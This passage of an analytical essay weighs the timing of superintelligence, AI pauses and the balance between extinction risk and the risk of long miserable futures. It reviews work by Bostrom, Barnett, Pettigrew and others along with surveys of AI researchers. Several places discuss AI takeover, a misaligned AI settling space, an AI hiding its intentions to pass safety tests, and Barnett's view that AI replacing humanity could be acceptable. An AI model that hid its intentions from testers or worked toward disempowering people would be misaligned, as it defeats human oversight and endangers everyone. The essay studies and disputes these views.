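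The last belief is the hardest to accept. A comment on the forum page for *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early version of the work, relays Carl Shulman's objection that the model treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world. Real companies and governments compete, and each suffers only part of the harm from a disaster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. They also say the result has no bearing on how strictly to regulate the use of AI or whether to slow particular kinds of AI, so a company could not use it to justify skipping safety tests. In the December 2025 version, they still hold that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may well be high.

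Bostrom and Ord are credited with noticing informally that slowing down can prolong a dangerous period. Apart from this, whether advancing progress has any value depends on how the future ends. If the Sun ends it on a fixed date, reaching a good or miserable world ten years sooner adds ten years of that world. If some later technology ends it and also arrives ten years sooner, that world lasts just as long as it would have otherwise. Ten years hardly matter in a future of a billion years, so an acceleration policy matters almost entirely through its effect on which future people get.

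#### Why the result does not cover misery

The catastrophe in these models is extinction, or an equally complete loss that sets welfare to about zero forever, whereas a long miserable future would set it far below zero. Part of the argument might still apply. If the danger of a permanent dictatorship depended only on the level of technology, and later technology made dictatorship impossible, it would be better to get through the dangerous stage quickly.

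But the reason for expecting safety later does not apply to a miserable future. The planner in the model spends money on safety to protect a comfortable future that everyone shares. In a miserable future, the people who set the budget may be comfortable themselves. Their victims could be powerless subjects or, on the wide reading, animals and digital minds. As people grew richer, they did not abolish factory farming, and more of them could afford meat. Better technology could also make a cruel regime more stable. Anyone who uses the growth model to argue for faster AI here must therefore show that powerful people will spend more, as they get richer, to prevent suffering they do not share.

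### The interests of people alive today

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive. He compares them to a patient who must decide whether to have a risky operation for heart disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

His simplest calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

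Bostrom then models waiting while safety improves. In most of his cases, the best delay is a few years at most, unless the starting risk is very high. In a more detailed model, researchers learn fastest in the weeks and months after they have the finished system, because they can then test it directly. The best plan is often to finish the system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also models a developer who launches early if safety tests go well and waits if they go badly, which works better than fixing a launch date in advance.

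In practice, this plan works only if the developer can stop at the end, which requires a comfortable lead or an agreement with rivals. A race to get there may leave it with neither.

Bostrom sets aside future generations and digital minds, and the bad outcome he considers is death. Including misery would change his calculation even for people alive now. If a failed launch could also lead to 1,400 years of life as bad as the successful life is good, each percentage point of probability for that outcome would count as much as two points for death. Including future generations could change the calculation far more, because the misery would not end with people now alive.

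In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the paper's online discussion predicts that people will use its calculation to support a vague feeling that faster is better. In reply, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom says that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view. Read that way, the paper shows that people alive now would lose a great deal from delay, but it cannot show whether delay makes a long miserable future more likely.

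Matthew Barnett, who argued that peaceful disempowerment could be good, also disputes the long-term case for delay. An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilisation, but AIs that replaced humanity could continue it, and their lives might be worth as much as ours. He thinks the usual case for delay therefore depends on favouring the human species, which a strict utilitarian, who counts everyone's well-being equally, has no reason to do. Critics reply that nobody knows whether AIs will have experiences or value anything worth having. That uncertainty is a reason to wait, since people could not undo the replacement. Barnett grants that delay could be justified if it prevented immense suffering, so his argument is stronger against delaying AI to save the species than against delaying it to avoid a long miserable future.

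### A pause that never ends

In 2023 Barnett put the chance that governments would hold back advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date, at between 10% and 50%. Some moratoriums end quickly, as the one on gene splicing did in the 1970s, but others are extended. In 2011 Germany suspended some nuclear power for what was meant to be three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. An AI pause is more likely to be extended if it ends only when companies prove that their systems are safe, because regulators would know that an AI hiding its intentions could pass the tests.

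A long pause also gets harder to enforce. Barnett cites an estimate that, in one field of AI, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result about every nine months. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $100,000 in ten years, so regulators would have to watch far more people. Bostrom lists a powerful control apparatus and a more totalitarian future among the ways a pause could go wrong. This danger matters for long misery because a government that could watch every computer in the world would already have much of what a permanent dictatorship needs.

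Defenders of a pause can answer that most countries would let it lapse rather than become police states. Enforcement could also begin with the few factories that make advanced chips, without monitoring private citizens. Both replies are reasonable for a pause of a few years but weaker for one of several decades, when old chips and better methods might be enough to build a dangerous system. In the illustration above, delay was worthwhile for 13 years when each year of waiting added 0.02 points of risk. If enforcement raised that to 0.03, no delay would be worthwhile.

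Barnett adds that a very long pause might become permanent, because people would get used to living without advanced AI. They would then lose its benefits forever and remain exposed to every other danger. On the narrow reading, a permanent pause would make a long miserable future more likely only if one of those dangers is a lasting tyranny, or if the pause itself produces one.

### A less careful developer

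If only careful developers stop, someone else may build superintelligence first. In an invented example, a careful developer's system has a 0.5% chance of leading to lasting misery and a careless developer's has a 2% chance. The careless developer has a one-in-five chance of finishing first, so the overall risk is 0.8%. If a one-sided pause raises the careless developer's chance of finishing first to one in two, the overall risk becomes 1.25%. At the 3% yearly improvement used earlier, safety researchers would need almost 15 years to bring it back to 0.8%.

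Bostrom warns that a pause could also drive AI development underground or into less cooperative countries. If the rules exempted national security, development would shift from companies to armed forces, with more secrecy and perhaps less competent safety work. That shift would especially raise the risk of a long miserable future, because it would make a coup easier.

These are arguments against pausing alone and against badly drafted exemptions. Most of them wouldn't apply to a pause that covered every serious developer, if the participants could detect cheating. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. He argues that people doubt this because they assume the dangers will stay as abstract as they are now. If progress is gradual, governments will be able to see what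 existing systems can do. The interview also considers the possibility that progress speeds up sharply once AI improves itself, which could put the first company to reach that point many effective years ahead. Governments would then have little time to react to the evidence, so the agreement Ord hopes for depends on progress staying slow long enough for people to notice the dangers.

### Suffering that continues in the meantime

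Delay has a downside even if nothing new goes wrong. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, many of them after long illness, and factory farming continues. Advanced AI might develop cures for these illnesses and make meat without animals cheap enough to replace factory farms.

Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain if advanced AI arrives early. They have less to lose if it goes badly, and many will not live to see a later, safer launch. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as it should under many theories of justice, the best launch date is earlier.

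But advanced AI could go wrong on a much larger scale. At 70 billion a year, a twenty-year delay would mean 1.4 trillion more animals killed on farms, while the earlier example imagined 10¹⁶ digital minds suffering. Counting only the number of victims, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that outcome by more than 0.014 percentage points, even if AI would otherwise have ended farming on the first day of the delay. Someone who doubts that digital minds can suffer should use a much smaller number than 10¹⁶, whereas the animals on farms certainly exist now.

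People may also get some of the relief without superintelligence. More specialised AI could still work on medicine during a pause in the most advanced systems, although Bostrom expects clinical trials to make this slow. He calculates that if people became confident of a 90% drop in age-related decline within five years, waiting fifty years for superintelligence would lose fewer lives than waiting ten years under today's conditions. Ending factory farming depends on AI even less, since governments could restrict it now. If voters do not want that, more advanced AI may not change their minds, and faster economic growth could increase the demand for meat.

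### Whether time makes the world wiser

Tomasik, who writes for people whose main aim is to reduce suffering, thinks the world should become more peaceful, democratic and enlightened before anyone builds technology that could do permanent harm. He considers faster technology probably harmful on balance, with many exceptions, because powerful tools arrive before people have worked out how to use them in ways that many value systems could accept. He thinks people probably should not speed up computer hardware and artificial consciousness in particular. He would rather speed up social science, philosophy and institutions that help rivals cooperate.

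His view improves on a simple case for delay because it gives people something to do with the time. Better cooperation would make races less reckless and bargaining failures between AIs less likely. Wider sympathy would help animals and digital minds, which technical safety work can leave out. Wider sympathy would also reduce the risk of people controlling AI perfectly and using it cruelly.

More time may not bring such a world. Past progress has helped people but not livestock, so it supports hope mainly for beings who can demand better treatment. Political conditions can also get worse. McAleese warns that war or the effects of climate change could make cooperation harder. Bostrom adds that a pause might cause a recession and lead people to see the world as a fight over fixed resources. But a rapid AI boom could strain cooperation at least as much, by putting people out of work and giving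 every government a reason to fear falling behind.

In the 13-year illustration, preparation cuts the danger by 3% a year while politics stays the same. If worsening politics adds back 1% a year, the net fall is about 2% and delay is no longer worthwhile. If better institutions and wider sympathy instead remove another 3% a year, the danger falls by about 6% a year and delay is worthwhile for about 18 years.

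## Combine the effects in one estimate

Faster AI may make human extinction more likely, which would lower the chance of a long miserable future because nobody would be left to live through it. It may also make such a future more likely if people survive. When a simple calculation combines these effects, the change in the survivors' prospects usually affects the result more than the added risk of extinction.

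### The basic sum

Let *E* be the chance that humanity goes extinct within about a century, from AI or anything else. Let *m* be the chance of a long miserable future if humanity does not. On the narrow reading, the overall chance of a long miserable future is

*L* = (1 − *E*)*m*.

An estimate of *m* has to allow for the chance that survivors die out a few centuries later, before their misery has lasted long enough to count.

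Suppose, with invented numbers, that faster AI raises *E* from 10% to 12% and *m* from 1% to 1.1%. Then *L* rises from 0.90 × 1% = 0.90% to 0.88 × 1.1% = 0.968%. The higher extinction risk alone would have lowered *L* to 0.88%, but the 0.1-percentage-point rise in *m* more than offsets that.

A much smaller rise would have been enough. *L* would have stayed at 0.90% if *m* had gone up to 0.90% ÷ 0.88, or 1.023%, which is a rise of only 2.3% of its original value. In general, if a policy changes *E* to *E*′ and *m* to *m*′, it lowers *L* only if

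*m*′ ÷ *m* < (1 − *E*) ÷ (1 − *E*′).

As a rough rule, faster AI that makes extinction more likely lowers *L* only if *m* rises by a smaller percentage than the chance of survival falls. The rule is nearly exact for small changes. Here the chance of survival falls by 2.2%, and *L* falls unless *m* rises by at least 2.3%.

This condition depends on *m* only through its proportional change, so it works whether *m* is 1% or one in a million. This helps because nobody knows which is closer. The starting level of *E* also matters less than one might expect.

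| Chance of extinction before | Chance of extinction after | Rise in *m*, as a share of itself, that leaves *L* unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 12% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 52% | 4.2% |
| 70% | 72% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 30% | 28.6% |

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 3% and someone who puts it at 50% should both conclude that a policy raises *L* if they think it would add two percentage points to that risk and make misery among survivors as little as 5% more likely. Extinction has a large effect on the estimate only when a policy greatly increases its risk, as in the last row.

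A 5% rise in *m* is small. If a coup were the only way to reach a long miserable future, and faster AI raised the chance of a successful coup from 1 in 20 to 1 in 18, *m* would rise by 11% (these figures are also invented). But *m* could also fall, for example if faster AI left less time for a lasting tyranny to form beforehand. In that case, a policy could raise the chance of extinction and lower *L*, because the higher chance of extinction and the lower *m* would both reduce *L*.

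Faster AI might also make extinction less likely by protecting people from engineered pandemics. If *E* fell from 10% to 8%, *L* would rise unless *m* fell by at least 2.2% of its original value, because people would be more likely to survive and some of the futures in which they did would be miserable.

### When AI outlives humanity

The basic sum assumes that human extinction rules out a long miserable future. On the wide reading, that is wrong if AI systems kill everyone and keep operating. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, think a misaligned AI would probably settle space after humanity was gone, and might create many digital minds to do its work.

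Let *c* be the share of extinctions that leave an AI civilisation behind, and *a* the chance that such a civilisation causes vast suffering. On this reading *m* has to meet the same standard, so it becomes the chance of vast suffering if humanity survives. The sum is then

*L* = (1 − *E*)*m* + *Eca*.

Each extra percentage point of extinction risk lowers *L* by *m* points and raises it by *ca* points. A higher extinction risk therefore lowers *L* only when *ca* is less than *m*.

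If *c* = 0.8, *a* = 1% and *m* stays at 1%, raising *E* from 10% to 12% lowers *L* from 0.98% to 0.976%. This fall is a fifth of the fall in the basic sum, and a rise in *m* from 1% to 1.005% would cancel it. If *a* were 2%, the same rise in *E* would increase *L* from 1.06% to 1.072%.

The proportional change in *m* is no longer enough to determine the direction of the effect, because we also have to compare *a* with *m*. At *c* = 0.8, extinction lowers *L* only if an AI civilisation is less than 1.25 times as likely as surviving humans to cause vast suffering. Tomasik's made-up scores for the two were almost equal, but he was scoring the amount of suffering rather than its likelihood.

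Brauner and Grosse-Holz say more confidently that nearly all moral views would prefer space settled by beings with human-inspired values to space settled by an AI with arbitrary ones. This may be right, but it doesn't show that *a* is larger than *m*. In their algebra, non-human settlers produce a worse ratio of good to bad than humans would, but also less of both. Suppose humans would produce 60 units of good and 40 of bad. If an AI had half that ratio and a fifth of the total, it would produce about 9 units of good and 11 of bad. The human future would be far better on balance but would contain more than three times as much suffering.

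The value of *c*, the share of extinctions that leave AI running, is also easy to get wrong, because the extinctions a policy adds can change it. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10%, with four points from wars and pandemics that leave no AI running and six from AI systems that always survive. Then *c* is 0.6. If faster AI adds two points, both from AI systems that survive, *c* rises to about 0.67. With *a* and *m* both at 1%, *L* stays at 0.96%, but keeping *c* at 0.6 would wrongly show a fall to 0.952%. Some of the added extinctions might involve people using AI to build a virus, and those could leave no AI running. But to the extent that faster AI causes extinction through takeover, the added extinctions are the kind that do least to prevent suffering, because the AI survives.

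### What surveys and forecasts offer

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In its best-known question, it asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for this wording in 2023. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

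Only about 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. In an online discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, which reported the 2023 results, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a strong version of this bias. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, the true share giving a chance of at least 10% would be about 20%, instead of the reported 40%. Even under that assumption, the 2024 share would be about 26%, down from the reported 51%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

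A more basic problem with the sum is that this question combines two outcomes with opposite effects on *L*. Extinction lowers *L* by removing the people who might have suffered, while disempowerment raises it by leaving them alive and less able to escape. A researcher who answers 10% has not said how much of that is extinction and how much is disempowerment, and the table shows how much the split affects *L*. The table assumes, for illustration, that 5% of futures with disempowered survivors are long and miserable, that 0.5% of futures with people in control are, and that only AI causes extinction.

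| How the 10% divides | *E* | *m* | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All extinction | 10% | 0.50% | 0.45% |
| Half and half | 5% | 0.74% | 0.70% |
| All disempowerment | 0% | 0.95% | 0.95% |

The same survey answer is compatible with one value of *L* and with another more than twice as large. For the same reason, the rise in the median between 2023 and 2024 doesn't show whether researchers now think a long miserable future is more or less likely. Respondents also don't necessarily regard disempowerment as bad. A reader commenting on *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition* points out that some apparently inconsistent answers make sense if a few researchers think disempowerment would be good.

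People often leave out the second half of the question, about disempowerment, when they repeat the results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that researchers in 2023 gave a mean estimate of 14.4% for the risk of extinction within 100 years, but the question they answered covered both extinction and disempowerment. A few lines later, the paper warns that people use "doom" to mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general.

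Some forecasts cover only extinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute produced an estimate of about 3% for the chance of human extinction from AI this century. Individual forecasts varied widely, from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, excluding people who answered exactly zero.

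Current and former researchers at AI companies have given higher numbers. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two other estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

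Averaging these figures would be a mistake, because *E* covers about a century and makes no assumption about regulation. Even Hubinger's figure is hard to convert to those terms. A 10% risk in every decade would compound to 65% over a century, but if most of the danger comes once, in the transition to advanced AI, the figure for the century might be little higher than the figure for the decade. The figures are also the opinions of people who chose to speak publicly, though those opinions are informed. The break-even table is somewhat reassuring, since moving from 3% to 70% changes the required rise in *m* only from about 2% to 7%.

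Other surveys use thresholds that are too low for *E*. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic between 2025 and 2030, but "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Such a disaster could leave more than seven billion people alive. They would count as survivors in the estimate, and the disaster's effect on their politics would affect *m*.

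None of these surveys includes a question about *m*. The closest question in the AI Impacts survey was about concerns over the next thirty years, and roughly 70% of researchers answered that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. Portfolio reports this alongside the extinction figures, but people can be very concerned about something they think unlikely. On the wide reading, the fifth of Caviola and Saad's respondents who expected digital minds to fare badly overall were considering only the first ten years, which is too short to count as a long miserable future. Pettigrew's figure for long misery is only an illustration. The evidence for *E* is therefore weak, and there is almost none for *m*.

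Good estimates of both would not be enough to judge a policy, because we would also need to know how much the policy would change them. In 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Researchers were divided, with 34% choosing faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. Their optimism may also reflect benefits such as cures for cancer, rather than a lower risk of a long miserable future.

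A more useful survey would ask each respondent to divide 100% among three outcomes: extinction, survival with lasting disempowerment, and survival with people in control. It would then ask how likely long misery is under each of the two survival outcomes, and repeat all the questions for AI that arrives five years earlier. The answers would still be guesses, but they would address the quantities that the estimate needs.

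### Errors that change the answer

*L* can fall even when the overall outlook gets worse. If a reckless policy raises *E* from 10% to 60% and leaves *m* at 1%, *L* falls from 0.90% to 0.40%, but the chance that humanity survives and avoids long misery also falls, from 89.1% to 39.6%. *L* also doesn't measure how bad the miserable futures are or how good the others are, so it would stay the same if a policy made the worst futures ten times worse or turned a flourishing future into a dull one. Any report of *L* should therefore include the chance of extinction and the chance of a decent future.

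Counting the same mechanism twice is harder to notice. Someone who believes faster AI makes takeovers more likely may raise *E* because takeovers kill people, and then also raise *m* because takeovers are bad for people. A takeover that kills everyone belongs only in *E*. If the AI then runs painful simulations, that suffering belongs in *Eca*, not in *m*.

One way to avoid this is to imagine a thousand possible futures and move each only once. The table below does so on the narrow reading. It uses the same invented chances of misery as before, 5% for disempowered survivors and 0.5% for people in control.

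| Effect of faster AI | Extinct | Disempowered | In control | Miserable futures | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 800 | 9.0 | 1.00% |
| Kills people in 20 futures where they would have been in control | 120 | 100 | 780 | 8.9 | 1.01% |
| Kills people in 20 futures where they would have been disempowered | 120 | 80 | 800 | 8.0 | 0.91% |
| Kills people in 20 futures and disempowers them in 40, all of which would have had people in control | 120 | 140 | 740 | 10.7 | 1.22% |

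*E* rises from 10% to 12% in each of the last three rows, but *L* ends up at 0.89%, 0.80% or 1.07%. In the third row, *m* falls even though no survivor is any safer, because the AI kills people who were more likely than others to end up miserable. Extinction and misery are not independent, so anyone who changes *E* while holding *m* fixed is assuming something about which futures disappear.

People also tend to treat invented inputs as findings after repeating them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate whether a surviving humanity would relieve more suffering elsewhere in the universe than it would create. They assume a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings we would come to care about, and that if it does, a quarter of altruistic effort would go to reducing what is bad in those beings' lives. They also assume that future people would spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as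 on the opposite. On these figures, humanity would relieve about twice as much suffering as it created. If people spent only 10 times as much on altruistic aims, humanity would create more than twice as much suffering as it relieved. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call their inputs "wild guesses", so quoting the result without that label misrepresents them.

The same goes for the 0.968% in the first example, which has three digits only because it is the product of 0.88 and 1.1. For a real policy, such as repealing a waiting period between AI models, it is more honest to leave *L* blank and state the break-even point. If repeal would add two percentage points to a 10% chance of extinction, it lowers the chance of long human misery only if *m* rises by less than 2.3% in relative terms. People can then argue about whether a shorter time for study would raise *m* by more than that, without pretending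 to know what *m* is.

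## Test the argument for hastening extinction

For someone averse enough to risk, a tiny fall in the chance of a long miserable future can matter more than a much larger fall in the chance of a long happy one. Pettigrew bases his argument for hastening extinction on this. He offers it as a challenge to longtermists, not as advice. He doesn't want readers to redirect their donations because of it, and he admits he doesn't know what to conclude.

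The argument depends on a rule for choosing under risk, a set of values and probabilities for the four futures, and a claim about whose attitude to risk should count. All three are open to dispute. But even if Pettigrew is right about all of them, he has argued only for a peaceful and painless end to humanity, and speeding up AI is not a way to bring that about.

### A rule that gives bad outcomes more weight

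In Pettigrew's example, Sheila is a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species, however many she has already seen. She can go to Shapwick Heath, where she is sure to see 49 new species, or to Leighton Moss, where she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has. She thinks the two are equally likely. Under expected utility theory, she should choose Leighton Moss, where she can expect to see 50 new species on average, but it seems perfectly reasonable to prefer the certain 49.

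The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rule that permits this preference, called risk-weighted expected utility. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, writes it as a series of steps. Begin with the value of the worst outcome, *u*₁. For each better outcome, add the improvement over the one below it, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well:

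REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*P*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*P*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

Here *P*₂ is the probability of getting at least *u*₂, and so on. The risk function *r* represents the person's attitude to risk and rises from 0 for an impossible improvement to 1 for a certain one. If *r*(*x*) = *x*, the rule gives the same answers as expected utility. If *r*(*x*) = *x*ⁿ with *n* above 1, the person is risk-averse and gives uncertain improvements a weight lower than their probability.

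The worst outcome at Leighton Moss is no new birds, and Sheila has a one-in-two chance of seeing 100 instead. If her *n* is 2, that chance gets a weight of a quarter, so she values the trip the same as seeing only 25 new birds for certain. She prefers Shapwick Heath whenever *n* is above about 1.03.

Pettigrew stipulates that Sheila enjoys the hundredth bird no less than the first, so diminishing enjoyment can't explain her choice. For some other choices, no assignment of values would explain what people prefer under expected utility. Mogensen describes the best-known case, the Allais paradox, which uses a lottery with 100 tickets. People tend to prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble in which 89 tickets pay $1 million, ten pay $5 million and one pays nothing. They also tend to prefer ten tickets that pay $5 million to eleven that pay $1 million. Under expected utility, the first preference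 implies that eleven chances of $1 million are worth more than ten chances of $5 million, and the second implies the opposite. Buchak's rule allows both. If $5 million is worth twice as much to someone as $1 million, and *n* is 2, the certain million scores 1 and the gamble 0.99, while the ten tickets score 0.020 and the eleven 0.012.

Some philosophers don't accept this as a defence of the rule. They explain the preferences by regret, since winning nothing feels worse after turning down a certain million. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2020) replies to two critics who argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. One of them, Pettigrew, nevertheless uses her rule in his argument about extinction.

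### The imaginary charity

Pettigrew measures value in years of human life at the highest level of pleasure. He imagines a charity, the Quiet End Foundation, that works towards a painless end to humanity. A large donation to it raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and lowers the chance of every other future proportionally.

| Future | Value | Probability now | Change after the donation |
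|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | −1.01 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Mediocre or medium-length | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 | −10⁻⁵ |
| Early extinction | 10⁴ | 10⁻² | +10⁻⁵ |
| Long miserable | −10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | −1.01 × 10⁻¹² |

The donation lowers expected utility. It makes a long happy future less likely, which loses about a billion years of excellent life. It also makes a long miserable future less likely, but that offsets only about 10 million of those years. The loss of middling futures takes away another million.

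A risk-averse person weighs these effects differently. The chance of avoiding the long miserable future is already close to 1, where the slope of *x*ⁿ is about *n*, so the weighting multiplies a small increase in that chance by about *n*. The long happy future is the best outcome, and its chance of 10⁻⁵ is weighted as only 10⁻¹⁰ when *n* is 2, so changes in that chance count for almost nothing. The next table gives the donation's effect on the risk-weighted score, in millions of years of excellent life.

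| *n* | Less misery | Fewer long happy futures | Fewer middling futures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | +10.1 | −1,010.1 | −1.0 | −1,001.0 |
| 1.2 | +12.1 | −121.2 | −1.2 | −110.3 |
| 1.4 | +14.1 | −14.1 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| 1.5 | +15.2 | −4.8 | −1.5 | +8.9 |
| 2 | +20.2 | −0.02 | −2.0 | +18.2 |

Under the rule, donating becomes the better choice at an *n* of about 1.41. Without the middling futures, the threshold would be exactly 1.4. The donation takes a hundred times as much probability from the happy future as from the miserable one, so it is better only if the rule gives each unit of probability taken from the happy future less than a hundredth of the weight. That requires (10⁻⁵)ⁿ⁻¹ to be below 1/100, or *n* above 1.4. Pettigrew claims the result for *n* above 1.5, which leaves a small margin.

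This does not take an extreme aversion to risk. At 1.41, Sheila would choose 38 certain birds over an even chance of 100, and plenty of sensible people would do the same. But her choice between two nature reserves shows how she treats a probability of one half, while the argument depends on how she treats one of 1 in 100,000. Suppose her risk function is *r*(*x*) = ½*x* + ½*x*². She still takes the 38 certain birds, but the donation now scores −491 million, because under this function a very small chance of a happy future keeps at least half its weight. Two people whose valuations of every even gamble differ by only a fraction of a bird can therefore disagree about whether to end humanity.

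### Which of the numbers matter

Pettigrew's result hardly depends on the starting chance of extinction or on how much the donation changes it. He also considers goods besides pleasure, such as art and science, which would make the long happy future better without making the miserable one worse. At *n* = 1.5, donating to hasten extinction still comes out ahead if these goods make the happy future two and a half times as good, and at *n* = 1.6 it does so even if they make it eight times as good.

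Other inputs matter more, such as the value of the middling future. The argument sets it at 10¹¹, which is very low for something that may last a billion years. Spread over 10¹⁹ years of life, it makes an average year worth one hundred-millionth of an excellent one. If the middling future were worth much more than 10¹², the value of only a century of excellent life for ten billion people, the argument would not support the donation at *n* = 1.5 or *n* = 2, because the donation almost always replaces a middling future with extinction. Pettigrew could answer that good and bad lives might nearly cancel out over a billion years, and if the total were slightly negative, his argument would be stronger. Still, a risk-averse person who thinks ordinary human history is clearly worth having should not accept his conclusion.

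The chance of a long miserable future matters just as much. If it is one in a billion instead of one in ten million, the donation prevents so little expected misery that the loss of middling futures outweighs it, even at *n* = 100. Nobody has evidence that would distinguish these two probabilities.

In an earlier draft, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) notes, however, that some people think pain can be more intense than pleasure. If so, even expected utility might favour the charity. For that, with the numbers used here, the long miserable future would have to be about a hundred times as bad as the long happy one is good.

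In one check on his argument, Pettigrew supposes that each charity also spends some of its money on improving what happens if humanity survives. He compares the Quiet End Foundation with the Happy Future Fund, an imaginary rival that works against extinction. At *n* = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund soon becomes the better choice as the improvement grows, but at *n* = 2 the improvement must be very large. So his result could easily fail for a policy that changes survivors' prospects, as faster AI almost certainly would.

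### Whose attitude to risk should count

So far, the argument applies only to people who are risk-averse. Pettigrew extends it to everyone by claiming that our choices should reflect the attitudes of the people they affect. He imagines eight hikers roped together below a dangerous stretch of a mountain. If the leader falls, they all fall. The hikers don't differ in how much they want to reach the summit or avoid injury, but three are cautious enough to prefer turning back, while five would go on. The leader has no time to ask them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and concludes that when a choice might harm a group, the attitudes of its more cautious members should get extra weight. Most people are risk-averse, and he expects future people to be too, so even a donor who isn't risk-averse might have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

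Buchak's own principle is stricter and says that if we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume the most cautious one that is still reasonable. Mogensen reports that she sets the limit of reasonable caution at caring roughly five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half. For a function of the form *x*ⁿ, this means an *n* of about 2.6, well above the value at which the charity wins. Pettigrew finds the principle too strict because it would forbid a risk if there were even a one-in-a-million chance that a person would refuse it. He would instead combine people's attitudes, for example by taking a weighted average of their risk functions.

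That method weakens Pettigrew's argument. An averaged function gives each option the average of the scores from the separate functions. The donation scores −1,001 million for a risk-neutral person and +18.2 million for someone whose *n* is 2. If risk-neutral people had just 2% of the weight and everyone else had an *n* of 2, the group would reject the donation. The group would accept it only if risk-averse people had nearly all the weight, not just a majority. Averaging the exponents would help his argument more, since a group split equally between an *n* of 1 and an *n* of 2 would get an *n* of 1.5. Pettigrew doesn't settle which method to use, though the answer depends on it.

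#### Consent and caution

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that other people's attitudes to risk should count at all. On Buchak's account, these attitudes express a person's own judgement about how to pursue goals under uncertainty and are not part of what is good for that person. Someone who wants to help therefore has little reason to adopt them, unless they act as a legal proxy or an elected representative. This exception covers many acceleration policies, because elected governments make them. But legislators represent living voters, and the argument for extinction relies mainly on people who do not exist yet.

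They also explain the hikers' case differently. The leader should turn back because going on would expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This explanation fits other cases better. A surgeon may perform a risky but promising operation on a consenting patient without first asking how the patient feels about gambles in general. Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid this, since the patient may well be risk-averse. The principle also has to be restricted to harmful choices, or it would be wrong to give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash. Their explanation is more natural, and it doesn't support hastening extinction, since hardly anyone has consented to that.

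#### Respect for each person

Mogensen asks what it would take to respect people's attitudes to risk. He imagines two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who have the preferences in the Allais paradox and value money equally. Someone must choose one of two lotteries for them.

| Tickets | Lottery E: Afryea | Lottery E: Beom-seok | Lottery F: Afryea | Lottery F: Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | $1 million | nothing | $1 million | nothing |
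| 90–99 | $5 million | $1 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| 100 | nothing | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |

Afryea and Beom-seok both prefer F, which gives Afryea a certain $1 million and gives Beom-seok ten chances of $5 million instead of eleven chances of $1 million. But whichever ticket comes up, E and F give the pair the same prizes, with the names swapped in some cases. Pettigrew's method applies a risk function to total welfare, so it treats E and F as equally good. Mogensen argues that anyone who wanted to respect these two people would choose F. Respect therefore seems to require evaluating each option for each person, by that person's own attitude to risk, before combining the results.

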